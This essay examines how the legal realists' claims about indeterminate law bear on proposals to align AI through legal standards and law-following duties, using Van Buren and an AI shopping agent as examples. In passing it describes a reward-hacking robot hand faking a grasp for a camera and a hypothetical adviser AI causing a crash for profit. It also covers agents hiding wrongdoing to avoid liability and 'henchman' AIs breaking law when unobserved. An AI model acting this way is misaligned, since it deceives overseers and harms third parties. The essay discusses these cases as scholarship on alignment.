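# How proposals to align AI through law answer the legal realists

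## What the legal realists claimed, and why it matters for an AI told to obey the law

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users actually want, within limits that protect everyone else. Designers must convey those aims through written instructions, examples, or a score that the system learns to raise. If this specification can be read in two ways, the system can comply with either reading, so the designer has not chosen which behaviour people will get.

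Law is an attractive source for a specification of how AI systems should behave. Legislatures and courts have spent centuries working out what people may do to one another, and they have published many of their reasons. In a democracy, law also has a public authority that a company's own rules lack. Some researchers have therefore proposed that AI systems learn from legal standards, obey legal duties or reason as lawyers do. This field is called legal alignment, the use of legal rules, methods and concepts in designing AI systems.

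The American legal realists, a loose group of law professors, practising lawyers and judges active from the 1920s to the 1940s, argued that rules alone often do not decide cases or explain how judges decide them. Their argument is a reason to doubt proposals to align AI through law. If they were right, an AI told to follow the law may be given an instruction that supports two incompatible courses of action, even though the people giving it thought they were being precise.

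### More than one justified outcome

The realists' main target was Christopher Columbus Langdell, who introduced the case method of teaching law. Langdell thought law was a science whose principles a student could derive from reported decisions. *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy, 2021) quotes his view that a true lawyer would then apply those principles with "constant facility and certainty". Legal philosophers call views like this formalism. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) defines a formalist as someone who holds that the legitimate legal reasons in a case justify exactly one outcome.

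In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 essay that the realists treated as a founding text, Oliver Wendell Holmes had already made fun of the idea that legal questions can be settled like arithmetic. An eminent judge once told him that he never let a decision go until he was absolutely sure it was right. Holmes observed that people who think this way blame dissenting judges as if one side had done its sums wrong and would come round if it took more trouble. He thought instead that "You can give any conclusion a logical form." A court can always read an unstated condition into a contract, but it does so because of some belief about a community's practice or some opinion about policy, neither of which can be measured exactly.

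One of his examples is a contract to deliver a lecture, with no date given. One party thinks the lecture is due within a week, and the other thinks it is due whenever the lecturer is ready. The court holds them both to "a reasonable time", which neither had in mind.

The court in that example supplied a standard. Lawyers distinguish standards from rules by when their content is set. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is set in advance, while a judge or jury supplies the content of a standard, such as "reasonable care", when they apply it. The realists found the same problem in rules as in standards.

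Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, argued in "Some Realism About Realism" (1931) that in any case "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable", lawyers have at least two authoritative premises available, and that these contradict each other when applied to the facts (quoted in Leiter 1997, *Rethinking Legal Realism*). A judge can use deduction to work out what follows from a premise, but not to choose which premise to start from.

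The competing premises come from competing methods of reading. Llewellyn (1930), in *The Bramble Bush*, described precedent as an official doing again, under similar circumstances, substantially what he or his predecessor did before. Much then depends on which circumstances count as similar. A strict reader confines the old ruling to its facts, while a loose reader takes a broad rule from it, and the legal profession accepts both methods. Llewellyn later made the same point about statutes by pairing opposing canons of construction, the maxims for resolving doubt about a legal text.

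The result is underdetermination, meaning that the valid legal sources and methods of reasoning support more than one outcome. This claim is narrower than "judges can do what they like". Etchemendy's example is a teacher marking an arithmetic test, who could choose to read the plus sign as "subtract, except on Tuesdays", but nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is uncertain. The realists meant that judges still have a choice when they use the accepted methods honestly. The law also limits the permissible results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the claim is that the law may justify a judgment for the plaintiff on one theory, or for the defendant on another, and still rule out a judgment for either side on a third.

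Etchemendy thinks the realists showed that lawyers of more or less normal ability, training and resources often cannot find the right answer in hard cases. This is weaker than the claim many readers take them to have established, that hard cases have no right answer. Inferring that claim from the fact that able people argue a case both ways requires a further premise, and the realists, who had little interest in philosophy, did not supply one. The difference hardly matters to a judge or an adviser who has to deal with a case. It may matter more for a machine, whose abilities need not be limited to those of a normal lawyer, though somebody would still have to check its answer.

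### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

The realists also thought that judges often justify decisions with legal reasons that did not produce them. According to Leiter, the realists' shared core claim was that judges respond primarily to the facts of a case, meaning what seems fair on those facts, and only secondarily to the applicable rules. Almost no realist held that rules never count. The early American judge James Kent described deciding cases this way, first mastering the facts and seeing where justice lay, and then searching the authorities, where he "almost always found principles" to suit his view.

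The better evidence came from groups of cases. Herman Oliphant examined conflicting decisions on promises not to compete, which no rule in the opinions could reconcile. He found that courts struck down promises made by employees and upheld those made by people selling a business. Llewellyn studied a line of New York cases on buyers who reject a shipment. Under the rule, a buyer who formally stated some objections lost the right to raise others, and courts had applied it harshly even where the buyer may not have known of the other defects when he rejected the goods. In each of the harsh cases, as Leiter recounts the study, the market price had fallen and the buyer wanted to escape the bargain. The courts were using a rule about stating objections to hold merchants to their word.

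These are small samples, and the realists chose them. They show that published reasons can miss what the decisions have in common, but not how often this happens. Still, either of the two realist claims can be true without the other. A judge might reach by instinct the only result the law allows, or might choose between two permissible results for a sincere legal reason. A proposal to train AI systems on judicial opinions has to deal with both possibilities, because an opinion records the judge's justification for the result.

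Felix Cohen turned the distinction into a programme in "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935). He opened with a German jurist's dream of a heaven where legal concepts such as good faith and property exist in "absolute purity", without any contact with human life (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Lovely Little Legal Realist Rant*). Cohen wanted lawyers to stop treating legal concepts this way. In a passage Etchemendy quotes, he recognised only two significant questions about law: how courts actually decide cases of a given kind, and how they ought to. An AI told to "follow the law" has not been told which of these questions to answer.

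### Facts as a source of doubt

Jerome Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, thought most of this discussion neglected trial courts. In a preface he added in the late 1940s, after seven years as an appeals court judge, he divided the realists into two camps. Rule skeptics, with Llewellyn as the leading figure, distrusted the "paper rules" in judicial opinions and hoped to find "real rules" behind them that would predict decisions better. Fact skeptics, Frank among them, held that most lawsuits would be unpredictable before trial even if the rules were perfectly clear, because nobody can know what facts the trial court will find.

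His reasons are practical. Witnesses misperceive events, forget them and sometimes lie. The judge or jury then reacts to the witnesses with biases that may be unconscious and that no outsider could list, such as a dislike of high-pitched voices or of men in thick glasses. An appeals court reads a printed record, so it can seldom detect a mistake about who was telling the truth, and it usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact. Frank imagined two judges, Alpha and Beta, trying the same dispute over a promissory note, one of the most rule-bound documents in commerce. Their opinions would state the same rules, but Alpha would find for the holder of the note and Beta for the maker because they believed different witnesses.

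Drafting a better rule does not reduce this kind of uncertainty. Frank called uncertainty about facts the major cause of legal uncertainty. He did not count cases to support this, and his argument is strongest where oral testimony conflicts. Alpha and Beta would have less room to disagree about the facts in a dispute that depended on server logs, although someone would still have to decide what a user knew or intended.

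### What the realists did not claim

Leiter Reports (2022), the blog that Leiter edits, calls Frank an outlier among the legal realists and says the vast majority of them thought law much less indeterminate than he did. The popular picture of realism, in which judges do as they please and nobody can predict the result, comes largely from readings of Frank. Even he accepted that able lawyers correctly guess what an upper court will do in most cases.

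Most realists wanted to predict decisions and believed they could. Holmes had even defined law by prediction. On his theory, a statement of legal duty is a forecast of what courts will do to someone who breaks that duty. Oliphant's cases show how prediction can succeed where doctrine gives no single answer, since a lawyer who knew whether the promise not to compete came from an employee or from the seller of a business could have predicted the outcome of every one. Underhill Moore tried to base prediction on measurement by asking how far a bank had to depart from normal practice before a court would rule against it. Leiter explains the regularities in judges' decisions by what judges share, including training, professional experience and familiarity with the customs of a trade.

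The realists still saw value in drafting laws. Llewellyn helped lead the writing of Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model American law on sales, and put into it a duty of "good faith" that includes "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade". On his account of judging, courts were already enforcing those commercial norms, so the standard required them to do so openly.

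Social-scientific models of judging have predicted decisions less well than hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates the predictive success of the best ones as "better than coin-tosses, but not much".

The realists also limited their thesis mainly to disputes that people litigate, especially those that reach appeal. Max Radin pointed out that courts receive mostly marginal cases, where the outcome is hard to foresee, and that this makes the law as a whole look less stable than it is. Parties with a hopeless argument mostly settle or never sue.

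Leslie Green, a legal philosopher, doubts that the thesis will stay within that boundary. If a second respectable method of reading the law is always available, it should be available in easy cases too. The realists' arguments would then imply that no legal norm is mandatory. Leiter Reports (2009) describes this consequence and Green's suggested repair, which is to treat legal norms as reasons that other considerations easily defeat, often on appeal and less often in routine cases. In *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (Leiter Reports, 2024), Leiter called Green's challenge important.

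The scope of the realist thesis matters a good deal for AI. Most of what an AI agent does for its customer, such as paying an invoice or booking a room, would never reach an appeals court. If the thesis applies only to cases that do, "obey the law" is clear enough for nearly all of the agent's work. But an agent has to act before anyone knows whether the matter will be litigated. Agents also do things that no legislature anticipated, and these tend to produce marginal cases.

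People on both sides of these arguments use the word "determinacy" for different things. In general it means the degree to which law fixes an outcome, which can happen in at least four ways. The legal reasons may support one right answer. Competent readers may agree on an answer, whether or not it is right. A court or other body with authority may settle the matter. Or observers may be able to estimate reliably how likely that body is to decide each way. The realists denied that legal reasons yield one right answer in most litigated cases. Most of them hoped for reliable estimates of what courts would decide, and none of them doubted that courts settle disputes.

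### Van Buren v. United States

A recent American case shows that a law can have one of these kinds of determinacy without another. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database in return for about $5,000. The man who paid him was cooperating with the FBI. Department policy allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by means that include "exceeding authorized access". Congress defined this as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

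The parties agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the system and had used it for a forbidden purpose, so Frank's doubts about how courts find facts did not apply. The Supreme Court only had to decide what the definition meant, and in 2021 it ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, relied on the word "so". She read it as referring to a manner of obtaining information already stated in the definition, and the only one stated was through a computer the person may use. On this reading, someone breaks the law by entering files or databases that are off limits to him, but his reasons for opening files available to him don't matter. She compared the inquiry to a gate, which is either up or down. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on the word "entitled". He argued that being entitled to something means having a right to it, and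 that rights often depend on circumstances. A valet, for example, may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. On his reading, a sergeant whose right to search covered only police work was not entitled to run a search in exchange for money.

The majority and the dissent both cited dictionaries and claimed to follow the plain meaning of the text. Barrett added that the government's reading would make criminals of a vast number of ordinary people, such as employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy. She presented this as extra support for a conclusion the text already required. Holmes would have suspected that it influenced her decision more than that, and nobody can tell from the opinion whether it did. The three justices appointed by Democratic presidents joined the three appointed by Donald Trump, so the split did not follow party lines either.

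The case shows nine experienced lawyers, with full briefing and no dispute about the facts, failing to agree on one sentence of a statute. The Court's authority settled the question of bad purposes, but the justices still disagreed about it. Their divided vote does not prove that the arguments were equally good, since Thomas may have misread the definition.

In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether the gate depends only on technological, "code-based" limits, such as a password, or also on limits in contracts and policies, such as terms of use.

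### The agent at the login page

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to log in to their account at an online shop, check past orders and buy the same goods again. The customer gives the agent a valid password. The shop's terms of use forbid automated access, but its software lets the agent in. The agent's developer has told it to refuse any action that breaks the law.

If only technological limits count, the gate is up, because the password works and the agent sees nothing that the customer could not see. The shop might have a claim for breach of contract, but the agent has not hacked the site. If contractual limits count as well, the shop has opened its gate only to human visitors, and the agent may be gaining access without authorization. The text of the statute and the reasoning in *Van Buren* allow both conclusions. They also leave open whether the customer is entering the site with an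 elaborate tool or somebody else is entering with the customer's password. There are also Frank's questions, such as whether the customer ever saw the terms and whether the shop has knowingly tolerated such agents before.

Being more obedient will not help the agent choose between the two readings. Etchemendy argues that, on the usual understanding of the realists, the law would still underdetermine some cases even if every judge were honest and made no legal errors. He compares using law to predict such cases to using a perfect knowledge of chess strategy to predict what a grandmaster will wear. An agent that knew all the law and was resolved to follow it would have the same problem, if the legal sources really do leave the question open. It could refuse every doubtful task, but it was told to refuse illegal actions, and on one of the two readings this action does not violate the statute.

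Proposals to align AI through law contain five answers to this difficulty, some stated and some only implied. The first uses legal standards, and the long record of their application, to convey aims that no rule could list in advance. The second requires an agent to obey the law, so that it refuses illegal actions even when ordered to take them by its principal, the person or body it acts for. The third leaves unclear law to the courts and has the agent follow what they have decided or would probably decide. The fourth, interpretive method, tries to reduce the number of defensible readings through canons of construction, precedent and clearer drafting. The fifth relies on learned legal judgment, which is an AI system's ability, acquired from training on legal and other text, to reach legal conclusions without explicit rules for doing so.

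## Legal standards in place of rules

John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics when he first made the argument, thinks a developer could not solve the login problem by adding lines to the instruction about terms of use, passwords, and so on, because no such list could ever be long enough. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes that AI systems should instead learn legal standards from the written record of how courts and regulators have applied them. His research agenda, also called Law Informs Code, treats law mainly as information about what people want and how they convey it to each other when they cannot foresee every case, and much less as a threat of punishment.

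### Why the list is never complete

Nay starts from reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives an AI agent a numerical reward for its actions and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The developer can score only a tiny share of the situations the agent will later meet, so the reward is always a rough substitute for what people want. In one case, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball and had a human judge its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

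Rewriting an AI's goal tends to replace one problem with another. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, describes successive versions of an imaginary AI financial adviser. The client first asks it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes a gamble that has a high average return but could leave her with nothing. Its designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next version makes her rich on paper, but with assets she cannot sell without driving their price down to almost nothing. A still more capable version might bet against shares that would fall after a plane crash, then cause the crash. A client would not think to forbid a human adviser from doing any of this.

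Economists and lawyers call this difficulty the problem of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, and nobody can write one for a relationship of any complexity. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They argued that people fill the gaps by weighing the consequences of doing what their community regards as wrong, and that an aligned AI would need to do the same. As Nay reads them, they conclude that we mainly need AI that can replicate human cognitive processes.

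Nay draws a different lesson from the analogy. Contracts work despite their gaps because the law fills them, often with standards such as "reasonable" and "material", and courts have explained in writing how those standards apply. An AI could learn from these explanations without first acquiring anything like a human mind. Like the parties to a contract, legislators cannot predict every case that will arise, and Nay thinks this is why so much law consists of standards.

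He also doubts that rules are as determinate as they look. He cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets varied significantly, and they concluded that even narrow rules can be "problematically indeterminate in practice". The realists would have accepted that conclusion, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that the programmers would have agreed more closely about what counts as driving reasonably.

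### The fiduciary standard

A standard can cover events its authors never considered. Nay imagines a driver who obeys a 60-mile-an-hour limit and gets a dying passenger to hospital too late. A driver under a duty to drive reasonably could have taken the emergency into account. Nay compares a rule to a hand-written "if-then" statement in software, which needs no training data but breaks easily, and a standard to something a model learns from many examples and then extends to new ones. Most laws mix the two. Many American states, for instance, require a finding of intoxication above a fixed blood alcohol level and leave lower levels to judgment. Nay would likewise impose some fixed rules on an AI system from outside and have the trained model apply the standards.

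Nay's worked example is fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone entrusted with another person's affairs, such as a trustee or an investment adviser, to put that person's interests first, which parties to an ordinary contract need not do. He compares one part of this obligation, the duty of care, to an AI's ability to do useful work, and the other, the duty of loyalty, to its faithful pursuit of the client's ends. Loyalty matters more as systems become more capable and independent, so he would impose heavier duties on more advanced systems. A program that tracks a share index would owe its users little, while one that managed complicated private investments would owe roughly what a trustee owes.

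Under fiduciary law, any gain from a fiduciary's relationship with a client belongs to the client unless the two agree otherwise. A fiduciary who wants to keep part of a gain therefore has a reason to disclose it and ask permission. An AI that learned this pattern might disclose its conflicts of interest even if it was never told to.

In the last version of the retirement example, the client keeps her goal and adds that the adviser should "serve as a fiduciary to me". Nay argues that these few words let the adviser draw on courts' judgments of hundreds of thousands of actions by alleged fiduciaries. This should help with the unsellable assets, since a loyal adviser would ask what the client needs the money for. It helps less with the plane crash, because the passengers are not the adviser's clients.

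### Courts as referees, statutes as values

To protect everyone else, Nay turns to public law, here the statutes and regulations that govern a whole society. He regards them as a store of democratically endorsed values. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, shows that legislators thought this seriously risked an accident. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, a later and shorter restatement, Nay calls legislation a better source on public attitudes than opinion polls. Polls cover only mainstream issues and their results depend heavily on wording, while legislators who misjudge the public may lose their seats. An AI would use public law mostly as constraints on what it may do, and amendments would keep those constraints up to date.

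Nay admits that public law gives more guidance on what to avoid than on which goals to pursue, that some legal data contains political bias, and that an AI could find and exploit loopholes. The realists would add that people have to interpret a statute before they can draw any values from it, and in *Van Buren* the justices disagreed about what Congress had forbidden.

Nay is reassured that somebody can always resolve a legal question. Courts have the final say, but developers can also ask legal experts. Nay calls these "verifiable resolutions" and thinks that ethics, by comparison, has no outside authority to settle disputes. Judges already decide disputes about technology they could not have built, so he expects courts to remain useful for resolving legal questions even when AI systems reason about law better than any lawyer. Meanwhile, some of America's 1.3 million lawyers could rate models'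 legal reasoning during training.

In a footnote, he writes that legal standards have, "at least theoretically", an "objective" resolution, which comes from a court opinion. Standards are determinate in this sense because a court has the authority to settle what they required of the parties in a particular case, which the realists never denied. But a ruling does not show that the legal reasons allowed only that result.

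Nay does not answer the realists on this point. Neither his case for standards in *Law Informs Code* nor the restatement discusses legal realism, and the restatement mentions "determinacy" only in a list of ways in which legal provisions differ. Yet both versions place the project in the tradition of Holmes and later "predictive" theories of law. Nay adopts Holmes's confidence that people can predict what courts will do, but not his doubt that legal logic produces those decisions. The restatement puts more weight than *Law Informs Code* on specialised legal AI systems that serve as guardrails for other agents, and less on teaching law to every agent directly.

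### The 2023 experiment

In January 2023 Nay published an early test of whether language models had learned the fiduciary standard. Fastcase, a legal data company, supplied more than 18,000 opinions by American federal and state courts from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most extensively. He then had text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's latest model, break each opinion into steps, each consisting of the circumstances, an action by the alleged fiduciary or someone connected with it, and the court's view of the action (positive, negative or unsure). Nay also had the model review its own output, and he dropped the opinions where the model was not confident that the output described real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps.

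The models under test were given only the circumstances and the action, and had to predict the court's view. Nay scored them on the steps labelled positive or negative. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would have been right about half the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | gave no confidence scores |
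| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Nay took the rise as a sign that models' grasp of legal standards would improve along with their general abilities. All three models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The 27% may be so low because the models could answer "unsure", which was never the correct answer on the steps that counted. A model that often chose it would have scored below chance.

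The design is still worth examining because anyone who wants to train AI on court opinions has to make similar choices. An obvious weakness is that text-davinci-003 generated the labels and was then tested against them. Nay called the results provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data.

A less obvious weakness is that the description of a step can reveal its label. Nay's published example comes from a lawsuit over M&T Bank's retirement plan for its employees. In one step, the action is that the bank and its board "failed to review trustees' performance at reasonable intervals", and the label is negative. A reader who knew no law could guess that label from the words "failed" and "reasonable". The hard part was deciding which intervals are reasonable, and the description already contains that judgment. Several steps also begin with what the plaintiffs allege, so a negative label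 may mean only that the court took an accusation seriously.

An agent at work would know the date of the last review but have to decide for itself whether the next one was overdue. Frank complained that lawyers study facts only after a trial court has found them, and the same is true of the facts in the judicial opinions a model is trained on.

Nay's scoring also left out the "unsure" steps. That was sensible for a first test, since a prediction can only be scored against a definite answer. But the law may have been unclear on some of those steps, and a realist would have wanted to see how the models handled them.

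### Acting before a court does

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, which Nay cites, argues that rules are usually more expensive to create because lawmakers have to settle their content in advance. Standards are usually more expensive to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the courts that later judge their conduct.

Nay thinks AI reverses these costs. Training a model on past applications of a standard and checking the result is expensive, but the trained model can then apply the standard immediately and cheaply in any number of new situations. Used this way, he writes, standards "do not require adjudication for implementation and resolution of meaning".

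He is probably right about the cost of getting an answer, since a model can give a view on whether a review is overdue for much less than a lawyer would charge. But people find standards burdensome partly because they cannot know whether a court will later agree with their reading, and a cheaper answer does not remove that risk. When a new case differs from the old ones in a way that might matter, what the standard requires is unsettled until somebody decides. An agent that acts before any court has ruled must make that decision itself.

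Human trustees, like models, choose how to read a legal standard all the time. But when a client asks a model to act as a fiduciary, what she has specified includes whatever reading of that duty the model generalised from its training data. She may learn which reading she got only when something goes wrong, and if nobody sues, no court will review the choice.

This is in tension with Nay's view that only human institutions should set new legal precedent and that AI should have no authority to make law. Agents that apply a standard in millions of transactions would not formally set precedent. But courts often give content to standards by looking at ordinary practice, as they are meant to do under Llewellyn's sales code. If AI agents came to conduct most of a trade, their behavior could become the practice that courts consult.

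### Whether the applications agree

A realist would say that Nay has made the original problem worse. If judges can choose between readings of a fairly precise rule, they have even more room with a word like "loyalty". In another step of the M&T Bank example, the court takes a negative view of the bank for adding "expensive, poor-performing" in-house funds to its employees' plan. Suppose an AI adviser can put a client into a fund run by its own operator, which costs slightly more than a rival fund but has performed well. On what Llewellyn called a strict reading, the ruling covers only in-house funds that are both expensive and poor-performing. On a loose reading, it covers any adviser who favours an in-house product when a cheaper one would do. The adviser can follow the standard faithfully and still be unable to tell which reading to use. A flat ban on the operator's own funds would be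 cruder, but it would clearly rule this fund out.

The best reply to this objection comes from the realists themselves. Most of them thought that decisions follow the facts of cases more closely than they follow stated doctrine. A model trained on facts and outcomes could find patterns that no judge had written down, as Oliphant did in the cases on promises not to compete.

Nay's experiment happens to suit that purpose well. Text-davinci-003 converted the opinions under instructions to remove much of the text unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases. This left what people did and how the court reacted, which is close to the material Oliphant used. If the realists were right about judges, a standard with a long record of applications could guide an agent better than a neat rule that courts quietly ignore.

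The reply works only if the applications agree with one another. Suppose that courts facing the same relevant facts find a breach of duty in 60 cases out of 100. A predictor that sees only those facts would do best by answering "breach" every time, and it would be right 60% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of courts decides one way, such a predictor's expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. More opinions would give a better estimate of *p*, but they would not show what the duty requires. An agent that follows the majority would behave the same way whether the courts were split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1.

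Nay comes close to this problem when he discusses which data to train on. He separates uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as what citizens prefer, from randomness, such as a defendant's middle name, and advises against trying to learn the randomness. Disagreement between courts could be either kind. Oliphant's cases looked like noise until he found the fact that explained them. Decisions that depend on which witnesses the judge believed, as in Frank's examples, may continue to look like noise. Nay acknowledges that telling the two kinds apart is a major hurdle, and he does not say where conflicting decisions belong.

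The 78% score leaves the same question open, because the errors may have come from a weak model, bad labels or courts that disagreed with each other. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to group steps with similar facts and check whether the courts had reached similar results. That would be difficult with Nay's sample, because it pools federal and state courts that do not all apply the same law, and because disputes that settle early usually leave no opinion to collect.

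Agreement among courts would still show only how courts decide, which is the first of Felix Cohen's questions, and not how they ought to decide. Judges with similar training and outlook may also share prejudices, and Nay warns that many historical legal actions reflect institutionalised prejudice and partisan politics. A model could learn such patterns and predict decisions very well even if no legislature had endorsed them, but democratic endorsement was Nay's main reason for choosing law as the source of values.

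When applications of a standard agree and people accept the result, learning the standard improves on writing rules. The designers did not foresee that the client's adviser would fill her account with assets she could not sell, but a court would hardly need them to have foreseen it to find fault.

The agent at the login page gets much less help. As the customer's fiduciary, it should buy the goods she asked for at a good price. The shop is not its client, so Nay would have the agent look to public law for any duty towards the shop. Here that means the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the question about terms of use that *Van Buren* left open.

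## A duty to obey the law

A fiduciary's loyalty runs to the client, so an AI system that had learned fiduciary law perfectly could still harm other people. *Law-Following AI* (2022), a series of four online posts by Cullen O'Keefe, is mainly concerned with this harm to third parties. O'Keefe, who then worked on law and policy at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, observed that much alignment research aims at intent alignment, getting an AI system to do what its principal wants. If the principal wants something that is illegal or easiest to get illegally, an intent-aligned system has reason to break the law.

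*Law-Following AI 1*, the first paper in the series, defines a law-following AI (LFAI) as one that rigorously complies with "some defined set of human-originating rules". An LFAI interprets those rules as lawyers would and treats them as applying to it just as they would to a person. If a customer wants a box moved quickly, an LFAI may not smash somebody else's vase on the way, just as a human mover may not.

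*Law-Following AI 3* argues that rival nations would find it harder to trust each other's promises about advanced AI if their AI systems ignored the law. *Law-Following AI 4* argues against relying on vicarious liability, under which the principal pays for the agent's wrongs, because an agent that cared only about its principal's liability could avoid that liability by hiding what it had done.

In 2025 O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed the idea into a legal proposal in a Fordham Law Review article, also called *Law-Following AI*. Law-following AIs (LFAIs) are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them, much as agency law obliges human agents to obey only lawful instructions. The article contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when this serves the principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. *Legal Alignment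 for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which O'Keefe co-wrote, surveys the wider field.

Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that programmers would need to translate laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and cases directly and keep up with amendments. That removes a practical obstacle, but it also delays the choice of interpretation. A programmer who translates a statute must choose a reading before the program runs. The 52 programmers in Nay's speed-limit example disagreed with one another, but anyone could inspect their code to see which reading each had chosen. An agent that interprets the statute directly chooses a reading when it acts, perhaps without anyone noticing.

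The proposal covers only some laws and some agents. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law, to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and to high-stakes settings, above all government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that Congress fund government agents only on condition that they follow the law, with a specified method for proving it. The paper argues most firmly for this requirement for agents that carry out surveillance, prosecution or imprisonment, and takes no strong position on private agents. The shopping agent at the login page might therefore face no such requirement, although its developer could choose to impose one.

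### Legal duties without legal personhood

Existing law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that telling AI systems to follow the law is a bit like telling cows to follow it, because no law applies to either. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe treats this as a significant legal problem for the proposal.

O'Keefe and colleagues' solution is a new category, the legal actor. The law would treat an AI agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without necessarily giving it any rights. They argue that rights and duties need not go together, since the law already protects young children while expecting less of them than of adults. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it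 to do so.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds this part of the proposal the most workable, because similar arrangements already exist. Spanish law lets claimants sue some investment funds and communities of property owners that are not legal persons, and British law treats authorised unit trusts similarly. Regulators must approve the funds and trusts before they operate and can close them. An AI agent could have its own pool of money for paying damages and lose its licence after repeated violations.

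The gap in present law is widest in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping the medicine that protects the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but the statute allows suits only against a "person". If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. This is one reason they want to prevent illegal conduct through design and not only punish it afterwards.

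Legislators who create these duties must also decide how to apply laws that depend on what someone intended or knew. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer intent from an agent's instructions and behaviour, or from the reasoning it writes out before acting. They also suggest that legislators could write special offences for AI agents that leave out the mental element. They do not choose between these methods, which can give different results. One possible rule is that an agent "knows" any information in its input. The shopping agent would then know the shop's terms of use once they appeared on a page it had loaded, while a human customer who scrolled past them might not. An AI agent's duty under a statute can therefore be unsettled even when the statute's meaning for people is settled.

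### The bad man and the internal point of view

O'Keefe and colleagues explain the difference between henchmen and LFAIs with two ideas from legal philosophy. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences that knowing the law lets him predict. A henchman treats law this way on its principal's behalf, committing a crime if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. The legal scholar David Luban distinguishes the bad man from a "very bad man", who also refuses to pay the fine. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that, on this reading, a henchman is closer to the very bad man.

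The alternative comes from the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Someone who takes what Hart called the internal point of view accepts a rule as a guide to conduct and as a ground for criticising people who break it, without necessarily thinking the rule morally right. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could truly hold such an attitude, but they think designers can make an agent behave as if it did, and that this is enough for their purposes.

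The difference matters a great deal when a rule is clear, because a henchman will break the rule if nobody is likely to find out and an LFAI will not. But a rule can guide conduct only if it has some content, and accepting the rule does not supply that content. At the login page, a henchman would estimate how likely the shop was to notice and what a lawsuit would cost the customer. An agent with the internal point of view would want to know whether the shop's terms limit its authorization to enter the site. The henchman's task is easier, because it needs only a rough estimate, while *Van Buren* left the question about authorization open.

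Unclear law also makes LFAIs and henchmen harder to tell apart. An LFAI is supposed to be loyal, so if it finds two defensible readings of a statute, it has a reason to prefer the one that lets it finish its principal's task. A henchman would offer the same reading as an excuse. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from a rationalization. That may be difficult even when the interpreter is sincere, as the judge James Kent was. He decided where justice lay before looking for authorities, and the authorities he found were real.

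### Law or the developer's ethics

An agent needs some constraint beyond its principal's wishes, and developers have usually looked to ethics for one. O'Keefe and colleagues call this value alignment and object that the developer usually chooses the values. Their example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to produce pictures of white couples but produced pictures of couples of other races. Critics concluded that a few companies were building their employees' politics into products that everyone would use. Like Nay, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law because it has democratic authority, and also because independent courts review it.

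They also see practical advantages. People mostly agree on which sources of law have authority, such as the Constitution, statutes, regulations and court decisions. Legal rules tend to have clearer wording than ethical maxims. Law also has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning, which Nay also counted in its favour.

They admit that people disagree a good deal about what the law requires and how lawyers should reason, but they still think legal arguments are much easier to judge than ethical ones. Llewellyn could have accepted all of this. His complaint was that sources everyone accepts supply contradictory premises, and in *Van Buren* the justices disagreed over how to read the same sentence.

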